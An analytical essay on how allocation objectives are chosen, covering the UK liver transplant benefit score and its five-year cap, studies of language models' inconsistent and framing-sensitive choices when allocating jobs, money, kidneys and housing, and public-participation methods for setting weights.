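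Many livers never reach this ranking. People whose livers have suddenly failed come first, as do some children and patients who need several organs. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, and the doctors there choose the recipient. A random draw sends 10 per cent of the remaining livers, up from the 3 per cent planned at launch, to people with *variant syndromes*, a group of less common conditions. The scheme ranks these patients by waiting time instead of by score. In its first seven and a half years, about 2,400 of some 6,600 transplants from deceased donors were allocated by score.

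### What the five-year cap leaves out

Suppose Margaret, who is 65, and Daniel, who is 30, are both suitable for the same liver, and that doctors could know exactly how long each would live.

| | Margaret | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Life without a transplant | 1 year | 3 years |
| Life with a transplant | 15 years | 40 years |
| Total gain | 14 years | 37 years |
| Gain within five years | 4 years | 2 years |

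Margaret gets the liver, although Daniel would gain far more life from it. The cap excludes every year after the fifth from the calculation, 35 for Daniel and 10 for Margaret. Yet NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims, more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list, and mentions no limit on the years counted. Life-years within five years are a proxy for the first aim.

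The cap also makes benefit almost the same as need. Both patients would live through all five years with a transplant, so each one's score is five minus the years they would live without it. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that something similar happens in practice, because about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant is therefore around 4.5 years for most groups and hardly affects the ranking. That would explain why need and benefit did about equally well in the simulation.

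A slightly longer period would not help Daniel. Over ten years Margaret would gain nine years and Daniel seven, and Daniel would match her only if the formula counted 17 years. Real survival is less predictable than in this example, but *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* suggests that the effect of age depends heavily on the period counted. It compared patients with and without transplants over a period much longer than five years. The average gain was 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. The youngest patients gained less than people in their fifties and sixties, partly because they also lived longest without a transplant. These averages still count survival only up to a time limit, and the patients who had transplants may have differed from the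 others in other ways.

### Deaths before and after the launch

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared national records from before the scheme's launch with those from its first two years. Deaths on the waiting list fell, patients lived longer from the day they joined it, and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

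The score and national sharing began together, though, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. A patient near death in a region with few donors would have gained from national sharing under almost any sensible ranking. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing, or better predictions of need, explains the fall in deaths.

Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, covers adults outside the most urgent category. Before the launch, 10 to 11 per cent of them died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The pandemic makes the comparison difficult, because it interrupted the scheme for over three months in 2020 and temporarily closed four centres the following winter. Survival at ninety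 days and at one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. One-year survival can show that the scheme is not sending livers to people who soon die, but we can learn little from it about the decades that separate Margaret from Daniel.

### Equally ill, at different ages

In 2024, researchers used records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh to test how the score treats age. They started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease who had attended the unit between December 2002 and November 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers combined this information with synthetic data and calculated scores for different ages. They also used UKELD, a British measure of liver disease severity based on blood tests.

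| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Two other severity measures, used in the United States and parts of Europe, also showed no difference between the age groups. Nearly all of the gap in scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days, while predicted survival with one differs by 26 days. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, in the most urgent range, to reach such a score.

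These figures don't prove that the score is wrong. A person of 65 may well die sooner than a person of 30 with the same blood results. The Edinburgh researchers themselves note that death rates became equal across the age range after the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients. If the predictions are right, the severity measures did not capture a danger to older people.

But the researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate. According to the launch presentation, 74 per cent of the 1,029 people who joined the list in 2014–15 had a transplant within two years, and only 5 per cent were still waiting. Hardly anyone stays on the list for five years, so the records contain little direct evidence of how long people survive without a transplant. Those who leave early for a transplant are not typical either, because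 centres used to choose the sickest patients. The prediction of survival without a transplant largely determines the ranking, so errors in it matter a great deal. The Edinburgh study is also limited, because it used one unit's patients and modelled their scores instead of counting actual offers.

Some critics claimed more than this evidence supports. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 by other routes. The 133 transplants show that younger patients could score high enough, but comparing their chances with those of older patients would require knowing how many of each were waiting. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant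 algorithm* cites figures reported by the BBC showing that younger people waited on average 156 days longer than patients over 60.

### Errors that data can correct

One fault in the original score was statistical. If two patients were otherwise identical, the model predicted that the one with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list. The designers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that differences between the two populations may have caused the anomaly. For most of the first three years, people with cancer rarely received livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant then made two corrections, neither of which required changing the scheme's aims. It updated the model's estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped the score for patients without cancer from depending on whether they were in hospital.

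Even if the model's predictions were perfect, and Margaret would live one year without a transplant and Daniel three, the score would still put Margaret first. Anyone who thinks Daniel should get the liver in that case is objecting to the objective function, and better data would not settle that disagreement. They may want later years to count, or they may think a young person has a stronger claim because he has had less of a life so far. Others may see Daniel's three years of severe illness as a harm in themselves, even though he survives them.

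Many of the cap's critics might also dislike the results of removing it. Daniel's 37 years would easily beat Margaret's 14, and older people who were much closer to death would often still lose to younger ones. Someone who opposes simply maximising life-years could therefore defend a short horizon because it stops life expectancy from dominating the ranking.

The explanation on record, quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, is instead that five years of data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. Lack of data is a good reason to be unsure how long Daniel would live after the fifth year, but it doesn't justify treating those years as worthless. The designers could have used a rough projection and tested how much the ranking changed when they varied it.

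### A warning before the launch

The choice between need, utility and benefit was discussed publicly for years. Specialists debated it at a conference in 2012, the working group used simulations to compare the goals, and patient groups could comment on the group's recommendation in 2014 and 2015.

One of those groups was PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts that doctors typically diagnose in a person's twenties or thirties. In the charity's March 2015 response, *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*, Walmsley (2015) accepted the principle of allocating livers by benefit but objected to the five-year limit because it "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". Walmsley added that waiting does more damage to a young person's prospects of a career and a family, and so treated the limit as a question of policy as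 well as measurement.

The Liver Advisory Group approved the benefit rule in principle that May. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, each transplant centre has one vote, as does a representative for child patients, while health department officials attend but cannot vote. The warning had no effect, and Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why. They add that the developers' 2024 paper discusses the cap as a limitation but does not mention that it lowers younger patients' priority.

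Someone did question the five-year limit as a policy choice, but the known reply was about data, and nobody seems to have defended the limit on its merits. This is a narrower failing than the one in Arkansas, where the public notice never mentioned the formula. In the United Kingdom, the public body built the score itself, announced it and invited comments. The criticism that designers settled a policy question as a technical matter applies much more to the five-year limit than to the choice of benefit as the goal.

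### The review

In March 2025, the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients and their families to take part in a review of the scheme. The accompanying explanation gave the arguments for and against need, utility and benefit. It mentioned the five-year period when describing the calculation but did not list a longer or shorter period among the choices.

Seven patient organisations raised the matter that April in a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but asked for a review of how the score treats age, more emphasis on life beyond the fifth year, and a public explanation of the formula in terms patients could follow. They also wanted quality of life to count. One patient who had waited more than three years, and had become too ill to work, wrote, "I wasn’t living; I was existing." Under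 the score, a long and miserable wait lowers a patient's priority if it suggests they can survive without a transplant.

After the pandemic had disrupted transplants, the charity PSC Support wrote in *Liver transplants for PSC* that it saw no reason to believe its members were at a disadvantage in the way the press had reported. By 2025 it thought they were, and it linked their long waits to the weight the score gives to age.

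The reviewers presented draft recommendations in September 2025. According to *NLOS*, the response from the charity PSC Support, they proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. They also proposed extra points for certain diagnoses and a tool for calculating scores. They recommended that age no longer enter as an "unadjusted variable" and that patients be able to appeal. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old whose case the Financial Times had reported, had found that she could not appeal and that her doctors could not override the score. PSC Support welcomed the plan but complained that changes to the existing scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years after the responsible groups agreed to them.

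In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the review was complete and would move into implementation, but gave no date for a new score. Statisticians were already studying the likely effects of the recommendations, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). No decision on a replacement formula seems to have become public by December 2026. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

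The draft recommendations would change the score's objective rather than extend the period it covers. A score based purely on need ignores life after the transplant, so Daniel's later decades would still not count. If he and Margaret had the same blood results and age played no part, their scores would be equal before points for quality of life, which could put either of them ahead. But if Margaret really would die two years sooner, more people like her could die on the waiting list under a score that ignores age, and reducing those deaths was one of the scheme's original aims.

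## Language models as allocators with no stated objective

Critics of the liver score could attack its five-year limit because NHS Blood and Transplant had published the formula. An agency that uses an LLM to assess applications from a paragraph of instructions has no formula to publish, so critics have to infer the weights from the model's choices.

The boiler town could do this with invented cases. It might ask the LLM to choose between a child, for whom a boiler would prevent 0.10 hospital admissions, and an adult, for whom it would prevent slightly more, then raise the adult's figure until the answer changes. If the answer changes at 0.15, the LLM has in effect counted a child's admission as one and a half times an adult's. This inference assumes that the choices serve some aim and are not mistakes, and that the answer would still change at 0.15 if the question were reworded. Experiments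 from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Twenty mayors and twelve workers

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 LLMs released between March and September 2025. Each played the mayor of a small town and assigned jobs one at a time to 12 townspeople. The townspeople were smaller language models of very unequal ability, and the jobs were maths problems and factual questions. Townspeople earned a commission for every job they received, whether or not they solved it, so jobs were the scarce good. If one townsperson failed, the mayor could give the job to another. The test used 63 sequences of 50 jobs, and each sequence allowed about 100 rounds of assignment.

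The instructions told the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" but did not say how much either aim counted. After each round the mayor saw everyone's record so far and the current level of inequality. The researchers scored the results as follows:

efficiency = correct answers / computing cost
fairness = 1 − Gini coefficient
combined score = fairness × efficiency.

The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality, applied here to the number of jobs each person received. If k of the 12 townspeople shared all the jobs equally and the others got none, fairness would be k/12. A fairness score of 0.5 is therefore as unequal as six people sharing all the jobs equally while the other six get none.

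For comparison, the researchers also ran some simple rules. One gave each job to whoever had received the fewest. Another chose among the few people with the best return on cost so far, and a third chose among the best six.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest jobs first | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Best return first | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
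| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (May 2025) | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 High (August 2025) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| One of the best six | 0.534 | 34.3 | 17.0 |

The scores appear to be averages over the 63 sequences, so the columns do not multiply exactly. The 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64 on fairness and between 35 and 69 on efficiency. Random assignment had a better combined score than 15 of them, and the first two rules in the table beat all 20. Skill at conversation did not predict how well a model did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied for first on a public ranking of chatbots, came 19th.

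### Was it a utilitarian preference?

Shi and colleagues conclude that most LLMs have a strong utilitarian orientation. Every model spread the jobs less evenly than chance would have, so the pattern was systematic. But a model that sacrifices equality for output should gain a lot of output in return, and these models did not. Compared with random assignment, GPT-5 High gave up half the fairness and gained about 10 points of efficiency, while the best-return rule gained 88. Grok 4 did worse than the fewest-jobs rule on both fairness and efficiency.

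A mayor could have beaten all 20 models on both fairness and efficiency by combining two of the simple rules. Using the fewest-jobs rule on three fifths of the sequences and the best-return rule on the rest would give an average fairness of about 0.68 and an average efficiency of about 72.

"Utilitarian" is also an odd name for what the benchmark measures. The sum-maximising rule adds up people's benefits. The townspeople's benefit was the commission, which they earned even when they failed, so the total was the same whoever got the job. A mayor who concentrates the jobs is putting the town's output first, which is utilitarian only if everyone shares in that output.

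Some of the models seem to have relied too much on the table of each townsperson's standard test results that opened the instructions. Under Grok 4, the number of jobs people received had a correlation of 0.88 with their test results but only 0.26 with their actual return on cost. For DeepSeek-V3, the best model overall, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. But the test results left out computing cost, so a mayor that aimed mainly for correct answers may have had a sensible goal that the efficiency measure penalises. We can't tell from the choices alone whether a model favoured output over efficiency, used the evidence poorly or had some other aim.

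The researchers then limited nine of the models to explaining each choice in a single sentence. Their detailed figures show that fairness fell in eight of the nine but efficiency rose in only five, although they describe the models as thinking less and becoming more utilitarian. Hunyuan-TurboS's fairness fell from about 0.45 to 0.26 and its efficiency from 69 to 47. An agency that shortened its LLM's answers to save money could change who gets help without increasing output.

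Social pressure, by contrast, made allocations fairer on average. The researchers tested ten models with a promise of rewards for equality, a threat of penalties for inequality, or one of two gentler appeals to fairness. Promises and threats each raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 7 and 6 points, respectively. The gentler appeals raised fairness by 0.02 or 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most to the threat, gaining 0.23 in fairness and losing 18 points of efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 became both fairer and more efficient when promised a reward, so without the promise it had been getting less output than its level of equality allowed.

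### Judging a share instead of handing it out

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) puts LLMs in the position of someone receiving a share. Four pirates divide ten items of treasure. In one example, the respondent values the whole treasure at $236 and gets items worth $73. This share is *proportional* because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, which is $59. The division is also *envy-free*, a stricter standard, if no pirate would rather have another's bundle. Other questions use divisions that meet only weaker standards, for example that a share would become proportional with one more item.

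Earlier research had collected ten answers from each of 150 people. Han and colleagues gave the same questions to seven models. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, and the newest was GPT-5.6 Terra. Most accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did and other divisions less often. When respondents could see only their own bundle, people found 80 per cent of a matched set of shares acceptable, compared with 33 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. When they could see everyone's bundles, people found 86 per cent acceptable and GPT-5.6 Terra found 19 per cent acceptable.

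The models also acted in their own interest. In one version, respondents could swap bundles with another pirate, knowing how the swap would affect them both. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model swapped in over 80 per cent of cases, while people did so in fewer than half. A substantial minority of people made swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, but most models never did.

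The answers depended heavily on the question. People judged 73 per cent of shares acceptable when asked directly, but kept only 31 per cent when asked whether to keep the bundle or swap it. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, judging 25 per cent acceptable but keeping 46 per cent. In the written reasoning of three models, Han and colleagues found that answers to the swap question were mostly based on the model's own gain, while answers to the acceptability question were based on a standard of fairness. Replacing the pirates with siblings or refugees made little systematic difference. The researchers conclude that the criterion a model uses depends on the decision it faces, and that this is more than a reaction to phrasing.

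That would reconcile the pirate results with the mayor results. A mayor has a project to finish, while a pirate judges a division that someone else has made. A person could likewise insist on an equal share of an inheritance but, as a manager, give most of the work to the best staff. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since checking whether $73 is more than a quarter of $236 is much easier than balancing two aims over 100 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was tested in both studies, scored 0.44 on fairness as mayor, about as unequal as if five people did all the work. As a pirate who could see the other bundles, it accepted only 19 per cent of shares. An agency that used either result to infer the model's "values" would be misled about how it behaves in the other task.

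### Blame counts for cash but not for kidneys

Two more studies from the summer of 2026 have conflicting results on whether LLMs penalise people for causing their own need. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 LLMs in 19 configurations on cases where two patients need the same kidney and one has damaged their health through heavy drinking, drugs, smoking or poor diet. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose to decide at random.

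This is some evidence against a general utilitarian default. A kidney may do less good in someone who is still drinking heavily, so a model that maximised total benefit would have had reason to favour the other patient. The evidence is weak because the choices included a lottery, which most requests to an allocation system don't offer.

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. Blame strongly affected how much people received. Those whose need came from something stigmatised, such as losing a job through drinking, received $691 less on average than those who had made an ordinary bad choice, such as quitting to look for better work. Adding that a person had begun to put things right, for instance by starting treatment, raised their share by $795. Lukk notes that the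 public judges welfare claimants in much the same way, and doubts that software should copy those judgments.

The same study shows that an agency can miss bias in an LLM if it tests only files that are identical except for the names. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. Lukk then gave each name a different story, balanced so that over many trials every group appeared with every story. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups grew from $36 to $121. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. The models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than White ones when scoring them individually, but placed Asian claimants slightly lower when ranking them side by side. These gaps are small compared with the effect of blame.

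### One extra sentence in the file

According to *Framing Matters* (2026), earlier studies found that different wordings of the same facts can produce different answers, and that remedies such as extra instructions help only partly. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to office routine, in which a sentence is added to a file after the LLM has given its view. They queried GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 between March and May 2026.

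Two patients need treatment, and success would give either of them about 20 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Patient A has an 85 per cent chance of success and patient B has 82.5 per cent, so the expected benefits are 17 and 16.5 QALYs. The instructions tell the model to focus on relevant clinical considerations. After the model recommends how strongly to favour each patient, it is given one more sentence of information, for example that B is a primary caregiver and A is not.

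That sentence moved all four models towards B, and so did a sentence about B's lower income. A sentence about sex had no meaningful effect. When the researchers described B as "disadvantaged" and A as "privileged", or used similarly loaded terms for race and caregiving, GPT-5-mini changed its recommendation to B in nearly every run. Repeating the case word for word produced no significant change, so the added content caused the shifts.

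An agency might well decide to give caregivers priority, but the size of the effect depended on whether the model could see its own first answer. The researchers compared the two set-ups for eight facts in four models, and the effects differed significantly in 16 of the 32 comparisons. In 11 of those, the model moved further towards B when its earlier answer was visible. Two caregivers with identical files could therefore get different results because a clerk entered a fact about one of them a day late.

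Gibson and colleagues found that the effects shrank as the medical difference between the patients grew, and had disappeared by 5 QALYs. That is reassuring for clear cases, but in a system with a cut-off the most contentious decisions are between nearly equal cases, like the households at places 200 and 201 for a boiler.

### Homeless households in St. Louis

Most of these experiments use invented people, but *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires from 1,584 real households that sought help with homelessness in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Because the files were confidential, the researchers used two small models from 2024 that they could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model compared households in pairs and chose which should get transitional housing, a longer-term place with support. An algorithm then combined the choices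 into a ranking.

They ran the whole process twice for each model. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, depending on the model and the type of household. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the process sampled only about 40 per cent of the possible pairs. Agreement with the official vulnerability score, the VI-SPDAT, ranged from −0.20 to 0.22.

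The official score is a poor benchmark. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) explains that Los Angeles used it to prioritise people for housing until researchers and the community found that White clients tended to score higher and that it did not capture vulnerability accurately. The study therefore also compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions in St. Louis. Among single adults, a person who received intensive help ranked above one who did not in 69 per cent of comparisons using the official score, 62 per cent using Llama and about 52 per cent using DeepSeek, where chance would give 50 per cent. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than chance, partly because caseworkers can only offer the housing that is available. An LLM's ranking may differ from a flawed score or a constrained caseworker's decision for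 good reasons, but it is harder to defend when it differs from its own earlier ranking of the same files.

A simpler test gave larger models ten published pairs of households. When eight of the models were given only the predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven favoured the household at lower risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always favoured the one at higher risk, which is closer to the federal policy of considering vulnerability first. An office that upgraded from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 would have reversed its priorities without anyone deciding to.

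*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, June 2026) tested the same households with a more careful prompt. The prompt defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even after getting help. It also allowed ties and asked for a short reason. Agreement between runs was between 0.85 and 0.93. For Llama 3 8B on the families, it rose from 0.13 in the earlier study to 0.88, even though the new study used a measure that usually gives lower figures. The researchers had revised the prompt repeatedly to get consistent answers, so the definition may not explain all of the improvement. The definition is also a choice of target variable, and a council could reasonably have defined vulnerability as the risk of dying on the street.

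Agreement of 0.88 still leaves about 6 per cent of pairs in a different order, or some 14,600 pairs among 698 families. The models also made circular choices, ranking one family above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. This happened in roughly 2 to 5 per cent of groups of three, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. The final order then depends partly on how the software resolves these circular choices.

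All the models in these full rankings had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which makes them far weaker than the systems an agency could buy in late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a leading 2026 model on real case files. The instability that Gibson and colleagues found in GPT-5.2 suggests that newer models still have the problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem would be in a real caseload.

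### Treating like cases alike

A public agency owes the same treatment to applicants whose relevant facts are the same. With a fixed formula, anyone can easily check this by entering the same facts twice. An agency can often adjust a setting so that an LLM gives the same answer to the same text, but the LLM may still treat two applicants differently if their caseworkers described the same facts in different words.

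This variation cannot replace a lottery, because the agency does not set the odds. When decisions depend on wording, the odds favour applicants whose caseworker writes well, or whose file says "has begun treatment" when another applicant's file omits it. Human officials are inconsistent too, and a large part of the case for software is that it replaces them with one consistent rule. An LLM whose answers change with wording loses much of that advantage, and a single badly worded prompt can affect every applicant.

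An agency can measure the problem before it uses such a system. It could have several people rewrite files near the cut-off without changing the facts, and count how often the decision changes. It would have to repeat the test for every new version of the model or the prompt, since either can change the priorities as much as a new rule would.

An LLM's explanations are not a safe substitute for this test. Pokharel and colleagues report that their models' explanations sometimes gave reasons for choosing one household when the decision line named the other. A refusal letter based on such an explanation might contain reasons to approve the applicant. An agency could instead use the LLM only to extract facts from the file, such as the number of children or the months without a home, and then enter them into a published formula. Wording could still affect which facts the LLM extracts, but applicants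 could check and correct them.

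## Who should choose the objective

Even if an LLM only extracts facts and a published formula does the ranking, somebody has to choose the formula's weights. In the boiler town, that could be the council, its housing department after a consultation, a panel of doctors, the residents, the company that sells the software, or the software itself. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI & Government* says that economic and social aims often conflict, so a society needs some mechanism for finding and resolving these conflicts.

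### Six candidates

An elected legislature has the clearest authority, because voters choose its members and can remove them. Members hear from their constituents, but few of them could predict what a given weight would do to a ranking of a thousand households. Legislatures also leave many hard choices to others. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, writes that the US Congress may do this because it lacks the technical ability to decide, because the question arises only after a law has passed, or because deadlock blocks a new law.

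An agency gets its authority from the law that created it, and it can strengthen its claim to choose the objective by consulting the public. Its staff know the caseload, and they can learn from a consultation what the files leave out. But major American consultations attract thousands to millions of comments, most of them form letters. Caputo explains that agencies give priority to comments that threaten a lawsuit. Revising one number in the US limit on fine-particle pollution took three years and drew 700,000 comments. Many affected people never learn that a proposal exists. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that those who do take part may give up if nothing changes, a problem known as participation fatigue.

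Expert bodies know most about consequences, but a doctor's training doesn't settle how much a child's admission should count against an adult's. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about whether a kidney patient's small children should matter. Experts can also mistake a value question for a measurement question, as the liver scheme's designers seem to have done with their five-year limit. Independence protects experts from political pressure but makes them hard to remove. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court stopped Congress from shielding expert agencies from dismissals by the president, which makes it clearer who is responsible for their decisions but leaves them less independent.

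The people affected by an algorithm have a claim to choose its objective because they live with the results and often know things that officials don't. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues that allocating welfare by algorithm is an act of rule, which the people subject to it must authorise. It proposes letting tribal governments, tenant councils and other local bodies reject such tools within their own domains. But affected people have conflicting interests. A tenant council that rejects a housing algorithm represents people who already have homes, and those on the waiting list may have no such body to represent them.

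A vendor's only claim to choose the objective is its contract. It knows its software better than the buyer does, but it may be paid in a way that favours one answer, as in the Medicare trial. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that good performance does not give a company the right to rule. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, issues reasoned decisions on what the company's users may post. Abiri argues that such procedures can justify how a company applies its rules, but not its authority to set them.

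An AI system would have only the authority somebody gave it. It could work out the consequences of a thousand weights overnight, which no councillor could do. But an LLM's priorities can change with a new version or an extra sentence in a file, and voters cannot remove it or hold it to account. Abiri's question about who gave the system the right to decide would apply even to a perfectly consistent model with excellent judgment.

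The people who know most about an algorithm's consequences often have the weakest claim to choose its aims. Researchers have tried to reduce this problem by asking the public directly how much weight each aim should get.

### Asking the public about kidneys

In a kidney exchange, several sets of swaps may allow the same number of transplants, so the matching software needs a way to break the tie. Committees have often set the tie-breaking weights ad hoc. Freedman and colleagues tried deriving them from surveys on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

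They first asked 100 people which facts about a patient a kidney policy should and should not consider. Eighty mentioned age as something it should consider, 53 mentioned health-related behaviour such as diet or drug use, and 44 mentioned general health. Only 18 mentioned dependents. The researchers kept the top three. (Their question had used age as an example, which probably helped it to the top.)

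Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Each person judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible profiles. The young, otherwise healthy, light drinker was chosen in 94.0 per cent of comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4 per cent.

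The researchers turned these choices into a score p for each profile, using a standard model in which

chance that a person picks i over j = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).

The most popular profile has a score of 1. An otherwise identical patient who drinks heavily scores about 0.10, so the model predicts that 91 per cent of people would choose the light drinker.

The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores to choose among the solutions that achieve it. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because survey respondents had not compared different numbers of patients, such as two of one profile against three of another. In simulations of five years of matching, the new rule and the old one each found a match for about 62 per cent of pairs. Under the new rule, however, patients with the most popular profile got a match nearly twice as often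 as those with the least popular. Almost all the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

The researchers then kept the order of the profiles but made the scores nearly equal, from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed, so a narrow majority for one profile would have had almost the same effect as an overwhelming one. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), points out that the method always favours the light drinker over the otherwise identical heavy drinker. The 9 per cent of choices that would favour the heavy drinker have no influence on how that tie is broken.

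Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange because the participants may not represent the public and the study included only two ages, which is too few. They also say that patients, donors and surgeons should take part. The method could show a committee what some members of the public think, but the committee would still have to decide whether to follow those views.

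### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to carry surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but favours wealthier areas, where many donors are. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped design a rule for balancing need against distance.

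Each participant saw pairs of possible recipients and chose one from each pair. The recipients differed in features such as distance, local poverty and time since their last donation. A learning algorithm fitted weights to these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then picked whichever of the two models represented them better. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that the fitted models predicted people's choices about 90 per cent of the time, after many participants had answered up to 100 questions.

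When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The software combines the rankings using the *Borda rule*, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. A dispatcher sees the highest-scoring organisations, with an explanation, and makes the final decision. In a test on past donations, the combined rule distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the staff had been making decisions.

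Twenty-three people took part, of whom 15 completed all the individual sessions. All but one were white. Clients of the food pantries did not take part because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought clients knew too little about how the service worked. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Clients had no representative of their own, although an employee of an animal shelter attended the first session. Lee and colleagues acknowledged this gap and planned to look for ways to include clients.

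The idea spread among researchers. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) credits WeBuildAI with inspiring systems for content recommendation and kidney donation, and the University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* describes work on using it more widely. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes building AI systems from parts that different groups contribute, and suggests that those parts could vote by the Borda rule. However, the researchers assembled and ran everything themselves, and the paper stresses that they have not implemented collective governance. It also mentions weighting decisions by contribution, which in a public service could give the least influence to people who have little to contribute but need the service most.

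### A rule that won elections

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI system design a rule for sharing money and let people vote on it. Four players each received coins every round. One player always got 10, and the other three all got the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule shared it out.

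Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and three poor players each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. An equal split gives everyone 4.4. Sharing in proportion to coins contributed gives the rich player 8 and the others 3.2 each. Sharing in proportion to the *fraction* of their coins that players contributed gives the rich player about 2.5 and the others about 5 each.

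The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed and voted, then trained another system to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of real players played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
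| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated self-interested players | 57.2% |
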